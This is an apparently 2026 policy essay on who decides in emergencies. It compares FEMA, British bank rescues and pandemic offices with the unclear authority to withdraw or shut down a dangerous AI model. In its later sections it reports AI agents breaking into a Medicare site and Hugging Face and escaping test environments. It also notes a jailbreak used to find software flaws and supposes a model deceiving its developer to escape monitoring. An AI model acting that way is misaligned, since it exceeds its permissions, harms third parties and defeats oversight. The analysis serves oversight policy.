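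DHS denied there was a problem. Its spokeswoman said the Secretary reviewed contracts within 24 hours, although the order allowed at least five days. Noem testified that FEMA was deploying resources twice as fast as in the past. Another official, Lauren Bis, rejected the Senate findings and described the review as a way to "break through bureaucratic red tape", according to The Daily Beast's *Ice Barbie Kristi Noem's Disastrous Policy Ripped Apart in Scathing New Senate*.

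Noem's rule requiring the Secretary to review all contracts above $100,000 took no function away from FEMA, so the legal argument against it depends on the word "capability" in the act. An agency that must wait three weeks to hire a call center has less capability in a flood, when callers need help that week. The argument is weaker for routine purchases, and the act leaves FEMA under a Secretary who is entitled to supervise it. No court seems to have decided the question before Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, repealed the rule. He kept his own review for contracts above $25 million, according to CBS News' *DHS scraps Noem policy requiring secretary's review of all contracts above $100,000*.

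Personal approval by the Secretary is supposed to prevent bad spending, but its record on that is also poor. President Trump fired Noem in March 2026 after members of both parties had criticized large contracts awarded outside the standard process (Hesson and Shepardson, 2026, *US Homeland Security cancels most pending Noem-era contracts after review*). One was for a $220 million advertising campaign, which Noem maintained was awarded competitively.

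Late in 2025, senior DHS officials told FEMA to submit a plan to cut its staff by half. On September 11, 2026, Judge Susan Illston held that this violated the 2006 act, which leaves staffing decisions to FEMA (ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026)). She wrote that the number seemed "pulled from thin air". During the case, nobody would take responsibility for the decision to let on-call staff go in January. The government's lawyers told the court that FEMA had chosen which staff to let go, while the official then running FEMA swore that DHS had decided against reappointing 192 of the 303 whose terms were ending.

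The ruling came about nine months after the order, and Illston left the remedy for the two sides to discuss. The section of the act that protects FEMA sets no penalty and assigns no one to enforce it, so its protection depends on someone suing and a judge ruling before the next hurricane.

### FEMA in late 2026

DHS never carried out the full cut, and FEMA has rehired some of the people it dismissed. FEMA's staff still fell by 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300 (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). Mullin still defends a smaller workforce and points to investments in technology (Heckman, 2026, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*).

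The agency also spent about a year and a half under acting heads. Fugate told Frank that an acting head is in no position to start new programs. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as administrator. He had been acting head in early 2025 and lost the job a day after telling Congress he opposed abolishing FEMA. The administration has since given up on abolishing the agency, according to David Richardson, who succeeded Hamilton and worked towards that goal (Hersher (2026), in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*).

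FEMA's future is unsettled. In May a council appointed by the President proposed speeding up payments and limiting aid to the most damaging disasters. In November Hamilton told a House panel that FEMA needed immediate reform but gave no details (News From The States, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*, 2026). A bipartisan bill would take FEMA out of DHS and make it independent again (Federal News Network, *Unions nonprofits challenge FEMA staffing cuts in court*, 2026). It passed a House committee in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026 (Davidson, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*, 2026).

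### From Northern Rock to a weekend sale

In Britain in 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England looked after the financial system and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury controlled public money. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, told the FSA on August 13 that it was in trouble. Lloyds TSB considered buying it but wanted a large loan from the Bank of England, which the authorities refused.

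On the evening of September 13, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Savers queued outside its branches from the next morning until the government guaranteed their deposits on September 17. The government then spent five months looking for a buyer before nationalizing the bank. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, asked a parliamentary committee to define "in charge" when its members asked him who had been in charge.

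He had a point, because none of the three bodies had the legal power to seize a failing bank and sell it quickly. An ordinary insolvency would have frozen people's accounts, so clearer leadership alone would not have produced a weekend rescue.

The Banking Act 2009 gave the Bank of England the missing power to transfer a failing bank to a buyer or a temporary "bridge" bank without the shareholders' consent. A second law abolished the Financial Services Authority in 2013 and moved the supervision of banks' soundness to the Bank of England. The Bank must warn the Treasury when public money may be at risk, and the Chancellor can then give the Bank orders. Three institutions are still involved, but each has a defined decision to make.

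The Bank first used the new powers over a weekend in March 2009, to sell most of Dunfermline, a Scottish building society. It next used them 14 years later, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in California and its British subsidiary faced a run. On Friday, March 10, 2023, the Bank announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Insured depositors would have received up to £85,000 each, and many technology companies would have had to wait for the rest of their money. Over the weekend the authorities looked for a buyer instead, and before markets opened on Monday the Bank sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. Depositors kept all their money, about £6.7 billion, at no cost to taxpayers.

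The sale was much faster than anything the authorities managed in 2007, but Silicon Valley Bank UK was small, and a large bank was willing to buy it. The Treasury also had to exempt HSBC from some of the rules that separate ordinary banking from riskier business. Without a buyer, the bank would probably have entered the insolvency announced on Friday. Parliament partly addressed this problem in 2025 with a law that lets the Bank of England use a levy on the banking industry to recapitalize a small failed bank. Nobody has yet used the 2009 powers on a bank the size of Northern Rock.

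### Pandemic offices in the United States

American governments have created and dismantled pandemic offices several times. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the White House set up a directorate for global health security in 2016. John Bolton, then national security adviser, merged it into other units in 2018. Defenders of the directorate blame the merger for the slow early response to COVID-19, while officials who supported the merger say the same work continued. Neither side can show whether a separate directorate would have handled the CDC's faulty test kit differently.

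In December 2022 Congress created the next office by statute to make it harder to abolish. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general. It addressed a real problem, since nobody below the President had been able to coordinate all the departments involved in a pandemic. But its director could only advise and coordinate, much like Brown as principal federal official during Katrina.

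The office's first test came in March 2024, when officials confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle. Testing milk across the country was an obvious way to find infected herds, but the office could not order it. That decision belonged to the Agriculture Department, which did not order the testing until December. The situation was less urgent than in 2020, because most human cases were mild and the virus was not spreading between people, but the department also had its own reasons to wait, including farmers' objections.

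After President Trump began his second term in January 2025, the White House let the office lose nearly all its staff, although the law creating it was still in force. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the White House, resigned that July.

HHS has also reversed itself. In 2022 it raised its preparedness division to the same rank as CDC and FDA, and in March 2025 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that he would fold the division into CDC. In August 2020 HHS stopped FDA from requiring advance approval of hospital laboratories' own tests, a requirement that had delayed testing that February. The next administration withdrew that policy in November 2021. In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down a broader FDA rule on such tests, so it would now be harder for FDA to reimpose the requirement.

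CDC's own reforms are less visible. After the test kit failure, HHS OIG recommended, among other things, that CDC:

- write procedures for making test kits;
- make sure its response framework deals with the faults found;
- plan how to obtain staff and laboratory space;
- give someone in the response structure real oversight of laboratory work;
- adopt one system for controlling laboratory documents;
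- have every infectious disease laboratory use a quality management system.

CDC neither accepted nor rejected these recommendations. It replied that it had written a quality plan, described what its laboratories do in an emergency and moved oversight of responses to a higher level. The electronic quality system, which relates to the last two points, was still unfinished when the inspector general reported in 2023.

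The mpox outbreak of 2022 only partly showed whether CDC had fixed the testing problems it had in 2020. CDC already had a working test for that family of viruses, and in late June it sent the test to five commercial laboratory companies. That raised national capacity from about 6,000 tests a week in May to 80,000 in July. In 2024, CDC signed contracts with commercial laboratories in advance. It had therefore learned not to rely on public laboratories alone, but it is still unclear whether it can make a reliable test kit for an unknown virus, which it failed to do in 2020.

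### The responsibility to protect

At a UN summit in September 2005, world leaders responded to the genocide in Rwanda by agreeing that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if a state manifestly failed to do so. The commission that developed the idea in 2001 had also wanted the permanent members to stop vetoing such action unless their vital interests were at stake, but the leaders left that out. They did not create a force or oblige any country to send soldiers.

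Libya seemed to show that the principle worked. Protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in mid-February 2011. On March 17, with his forces approaching Benghazi, the Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorize "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Air strikes started two days later. In 1994, by contrast, the Council took 18 days just to agree on a mandate for more troops.

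The new principle probably explains only part of the Council's speed. France, Britain and the United States had aircraft nearby and wanted to use them, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. The Council had moved just as fast in June 1994, before the principle existed, when France had troops ready for Rwanda. The intervention's merits are also in dispute. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that the government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated.

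NATO's campaign continued until Gaddafi's government had fallen. Russia and China objected that the Security Council had authorized the protection of civilians, not a change of government. In October 2011 they vetoed a resolution condemning the violence in Syria, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Russia also had an ally and a naval base in Syria to defend, so it might have vetoed the resolution anyway. It later cast more than a dozen vetoes on Syria. The UN human rights office estimated that over 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the Syrian war.

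Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days. The debate makes a veto more embarrassing but doesn't override it.

### Why some reforms lasted

| Reform | Did legal power come with the duty? | Practice before the test | Who could weaken it | Next real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA moves into DHS, 2003 | Yes, but to a Secretary with many other duties | One large hurricane exercise, left unfinished | Congress | Katrina: slow |
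| The 2006 act | Mostly | Smaller disasters every year | Congress, or a Secretary through approvals and staffing | Sandy: quick; Maria: slow |
| British bank laws, 2009 and 2012 | Yes | One earlier sale and joint exercises with the United States | Parliament | Silicon Valley Bank UK: one weekend |
| White House pandemic office, 2023 | No | Little | The President, by leaving it empty | Bird flu in cattle: slow |
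| Responsibility to protect, 2005 | No | None | Any permanent member, by veto | Libya: quick; Syria: blocked |

The reorganizations differed most clearly in whether those given a duty also received the power to carry it out. The Bank of England received both the job of dealing with failing banks and the legal means to do it. The pandemic office received a job but had to persuade others to carry it out. In 2005, world leaders gave a responsibility to the international community as a whole, which is diffused responsibility almost by definition.

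There is less evidence on whether practice helps. British officials had carried out one real sale before 2023, but that was 14 years earlier, and some of the people involved had presumably left. FEMA gets more practice than almost any other emergency agency, yet it could not track its shipments during Hurricane Maria.

Putting a reform into law protects it from later officials less than Congress hoped. Officials weakened both the 2006 act and the law behind the pandemic office without a repeal, using tools those laws barely addressed, such as an extra approval, a hiring freeze or an empty post. British bank resolution has had less of this trouble, perhaps because ministers gain little by slowing it down. Lasting reforms are also not always good ones. FEMA has been inside DHS for more than 20 years, although critics have wanted to take it out since Katrina.

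This evidence comes from about eight events, which differ in almost every important way. If an unreformed system responded well to 40 percent of crises and a reformed one to 70 percent, one good response should raise an observer's confidence that a reform worked from 50 percent to only 64 percent. Three good responses in a row would raise it to 84 percent, but none of these reforms has had three.

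## Who would have to decide in an AI emergency

The rules for an emergency involving artificial intelligence (AI) are newer than the laws that reformed FEMA and British banking, and some take effect only in 2027. Suppose a company discovers that a model it has released to customers is breaking into other organizations' computers, though nobody told it to. The company has to decide whether to withdraw the model, and someone has to tell the authorities and the victims. If the company keeps the model running, a government has to decide whether to order a shutdown.

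### Withdrawing the model

The power to withdraw an AI model is more concentrated than most emergency powers. After Hurricane Katrina, nobody below the President controlled all the buses, helicopters and troops. Customers of the leading American AI companies, by contrast, mostly use the models over the internet, while the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a model) stay on servers the company controls, so the company can cut everyone off at once without asking anybody outside. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its Claude models for all users within hours of a government order. But a company cannot fully withdraw a model whose weights the public has already downloaded, because it cannot recall those copies.

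It is less clear who inside the company may give the instruction. Under Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

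The policy has only two decision owners, but it contains no procedure or deadline for taking a released model out of service, and no rule for what happens if the two officers disagree. Its timetables are long. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and has 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The company handles legal requirements in separate documents, which may contain a fuller incident procedure.

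OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has more layers of decision-making. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk.

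Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The February 2025 version left approval of a response plan to "appropriate" internal bodies and gave three councils as examples, which is likely to make it unclear who is responsible for the decision. Google added a section on governance in April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

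The companies wrote these frameworks mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but an engineer who notices the break-ins at 2 a.m. needs authority granted in advance, like that of the air traffic managers who routinely stopped takeoffs before September 11. Companies may well give their on-call staff such authority in internal plans, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

Fear of losing ground to competitors could also delay a withdrawal. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still says it would strongly consider pausing, and it promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when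 it has a clear lead. Whether or not this argument holds for a race to build better models, it is weak when one company's model is breaking into computers, because switching that model off ends those break-ins no matter what competitors do.

### Telling the authorities and the victims

The duty to report an incident is clearer than the duty to stop one. Several governments now require it, with deadlines:

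| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
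| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, but the EU's AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay" |

OpenAI (2026) presented its governance framework as an account of how its practices match the California law and the EU code.

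If a company discovered the break-ins at noon on Friday, January 8, 2027, and all three rules applied, it would have to report them to New York by noon on Monday, to the AI Office by Wednesday, and to California by Saturday, January 23.

A developer might not have to tell California about an AI emergency, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that quietly copies files from a dozen companies could fall below both thresholds. The developer would still have to report if the model had deceived it to escape monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the developer makes that judgment itself.

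These laws improve on some past arrangements. In January 1994 Kofi Annan's office had no fixed deadline for telling the Security Council about Dallaire's warning, and it never told the Council. A company covered by the New York law will have 72 hours to report and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The company must also report without being asked, just as a push system sends aid without waiting for a request.

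What happens after the report is much less certain. California's emergency office can receive it and pass it on, but SB 53 gives the office no power to make the company act on the model. New York's office and the AI Office may be reading their own versions at the same time, and each of the three could reasonably assume that another agency, or the company, was dealing with the problem. This is the clearest case of diffused responsibility in the AI rules, because several agencies would know about the problem but none of the American ones that must be told has the power to act.

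Nobody has a comparable duty to tell the victims. California and New York require reports to the state, not to the organization whose computers the model has entered. American data breach laws generally require the organization that holds people's data to warn them about a theft, but a hospital can't warn its patients about a break-in it hasn't noticed. The company that runs the model may be the only one that knows. If so, the hospital won't know to change its passwords while the company decides what to say.

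Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will instead require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find out beforehand that a company had no plan for withdrawing a model, but would be little help once the break-ins had begun.

Congress has passed no reporting law of this kind, and the federal government has instead made arrangements with companies. After the dispute of June 2026, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and to report malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews new models. The administration kept the framework confidential, and advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Secrecy may protect sensitive details about the models, but it also makes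 it hard for a state agency or a foreign government to know whom in Washington to call.

### A US order to stop the model

No American law was written to let an official shut down a dangerous AI model. The nearest substitute is export control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic on June 12, 2026.

At 5:21 p.m. that day, Anthropic received a letter forbidding access by any foreign national to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

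The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to find security flaws in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic had refused the administration's earlier request to fix it or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30.

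*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the probable legal basis. The Act lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

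Whether the law really reaches that far is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, and finds several weak points:

- The main regulation it cited concerns military intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreign national.
- Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code.
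- Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

The Commerce Department could respond that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the department's regulations don't treat a potential release of technology as an export. Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the President restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23.

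Salomé Pradas's doubts about her powers helped delay the Valencia alert. Commerce, by contrast, acted despite doubts about its powers, and Anthropic obeyed while objecting. One department made a demand with a deadline, and the models were offline the same evening. That was faster than almost any federal decision in the first days after Katrina, and it shows that the United States can get a model withdrawn when the company cooperates.

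The same order would be poorly suited to the break-ins, however, because it controlled who could use the models, not whether they ran. A company that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, and its American employees could have kept running the models. If a model is attacking computers on its own, removing its foreign customers may not stop it. A company that refused to comply could also cite the legal doubts and ask a judge to suspend the order.

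Commerce also has a power without a matching duty, because export control law doesn't make it responsible for noticing an AI emergency or for acting by a certain time. Michael Brown had the opposite problem during Katrina, a duty without matching power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that, without broader safety rules, one-off private letters may be the only tool Commerce has.

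In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A group this senior could quickly settle which department should act. But the director's job is to coordinate intelligence agencies, and he has no general authority to give orders to private companies. Unless the President gives the group further powers, it will need a department such as Commerce to put its decisions into effect.

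### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

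The deadlines are useful because, without one, the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank let known problems go unresolved for a long time. A safety team with the authority to switch off a model would also settle who decides in the middle of the night. But the accord is voluntary and leaves the decision with the company. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised this preference for working with companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The accord therefore does most for a company that wants to act but isn't sure who should give the order, and does little about a company that refuses to act.

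### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the clearest legal route to stopping a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

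The Commission has both the duty and the power here, as the Bank of England does for failing banks. Member states have no veto, unlike in the euro area's first rescue fund, though the Commission consults a board of their representatives before it evaluates a model.

The act's weak point is speed, because it sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding anything, and the Commission has to hear the company's side before it imposes a fine. If these steps happen one after another, they become a series of approvals with no time limit. The Commission could move faster by preparing a withdrawal order while still talking to the company. Even then, the order would apply only to the European market, and the model could keep running in the United States and breaking into European computers from there.

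### Coordination between governments

If an AI model in one country attacks hospitals in another, the government of the country under attack has to persuade either the company that runs the model or the government with power over that company to switch the model off. No international body can order a company to do so.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But each government would still have to decide for itself what to do about companies on its territory. In the United States, that decision would depend on the Commerce Department's uncertain powers.

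Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories reached agreement by demanding little of one another, as world leaders did with the responsibility to protect.

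Rwanda is only a partial parallel. Stopping the genocide required thousands of troops, which no government was obliged to provide, while stopping a model on one company's servers requires a single order from someone with the authority to give it. Consensus among states matters less in that case because one state can act alone. It would matter more if companies in several countries ran copies of the same downloadable model.

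### Proposals for a kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would fill the American gap. It came days after news that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order them to do so in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

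This law would tie a clear power to a defined emergency, which export law does not do. It would not work immediately, because DHS's cybersecurity agency would first have to write rules on which companies, models and incidents it covered. The fines may also be too low. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so it could afford to ignore an order for some time, although its customers and investors might not let it.

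Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked on September 16 for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip its usual procedure, but a single objection blocks it. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). He could not have defeated the bill alone in an ordinary vote. On September 15, Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that Congress had no timetable for voting on that bill or on two others about AI.

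Some opponents think Congress doesn't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it this way. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, defended Paul's objection partly on that ground. A mistaken shutdown would also do considerable harm. Anthropic pointed out in June that hundreds of millions of people had access to its model and that security staff use such tools every day to find flaws before attackers do. It argued that the standard Commerce used would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

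The more serious worry is that one official, acting by secret letter and without a published standard, could punish a company for political reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to prove. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from an extreme concern for national security.

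Anthropic does not oppose a power to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in June, days before the letter arrived, with third-party assessments and protection against favoritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Such safeguards would make arbitrary orders less likely, but if an assessment has to come first, that extra approval could take longer than the break-ins. Giving the power to a single official does not guarantee speed either. At DHS, FEMA's requests waited three weeks for Secretary Noem.

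Congress could get both speed and protection by letting an official suspend a model immediately for a few days, with the suspension ending automatically unless independent assessors confirmed the danger. One reason to suspend first is that a company can switch a model back on, as Anthropic did with Fable on July 1, but nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records. This argument is weaker if the hospital also relies on the model to run its wards, because shutting it off could cause another emergency.

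## What AI incidents and exercises show so far

OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026. Most emergency rules would have done little to stop them, because these were internal models in training and testing and OpenAI had no customers to cut off. The best-known break-in had ended months before OpenAI told the victim.

### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it retrieved data the public was not supposed to see from a statistics site for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not notice.

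In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what followed. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents. The last two dates and the notice to the Signals Directorate come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports.

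| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the Medicare site | 0 |
| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
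| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| By September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to become aware of it and another 29 to tell the agency. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government.

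The first 54 days were mostly a failure of detection, but OpenAI had some reason for alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. It found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old test runs, after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

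On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained to a parliamentary inquiry why the company had waited another 29 days to notify those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But more facts could hardly have changed the decision to notify them, and other intruders could probably have used the same weakness in the meantime. The extra month did not produce a reliable account either. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but in its later public post, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, the company said the model had retrieved some. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

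OpenAI was much quicker when the victim already knew about the attack. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In Australia, nobody was looking for an intruder, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

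Only OpenAI knew about the break-in, so responsibility for warning Services Australia was not diffused. The company was like the lone listener in the seizure experiment, who on average sought help within a minute. Unlike the listener, who had not caused the seizure, OpenAI could warn the agency only by admitting that its own model had broken in. Fear of blame may therefore have contributed to the wait, although Kwon did not say so and the published documents do not prove it.

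The nine days inside the government had more ordinary causes. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They found the email on a Friday afternoon, began checking its claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. Some checking made sense, since anyone can send a false report to a public inbox. But staff could have forwarded the email at once, marked as unconfirmed, and OpenAI had offered them a briefing.

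The company also contacted each agency separately. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) names four federal and state bodies whose systems were involved. By OpenAI's account, it told two of them on September 10, a third on September 18 and the last on September 24, so no official got all the information at once. Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September while he was acting prime minister, and said Altman did not mention the incident.

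In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for how it had handled its response. The company now promises to notify affected parties immediately, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none.

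By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching for more. A company that searches this hard will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so such counts are a poor way to compare companies.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had to decide how to handle a discovery that could endanger almost everyone online. They said they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

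According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the talks had been going on since the summer. They involved the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Google took part to a lesser extent. The public heard nothing official until December 2, which was still sooner than the companies had expected. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long each step took.

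This delay looks more like a deliberate choice than paralysis. A private email to Services Australia would have put nobody at risk, but publishing a weakness in widely used cryptography could help attackers before anyone had replaced it. The companies still haven't named the algorithms. For most organizations that matters little, because whichever algorithm is weak, the advice is to switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. But an organization that can replace only some of its systems next year would benefit from knowing which to replace first.

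The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. Officials feared that China could steal the work. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

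Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports their argument, since a pause at one would not have kept the knowledge from spreading. This does not address the worry about theft, because a smaller team gives spies fewer targets. In any case, the NSA reportedly made only a request, so each company could still decide for itself.

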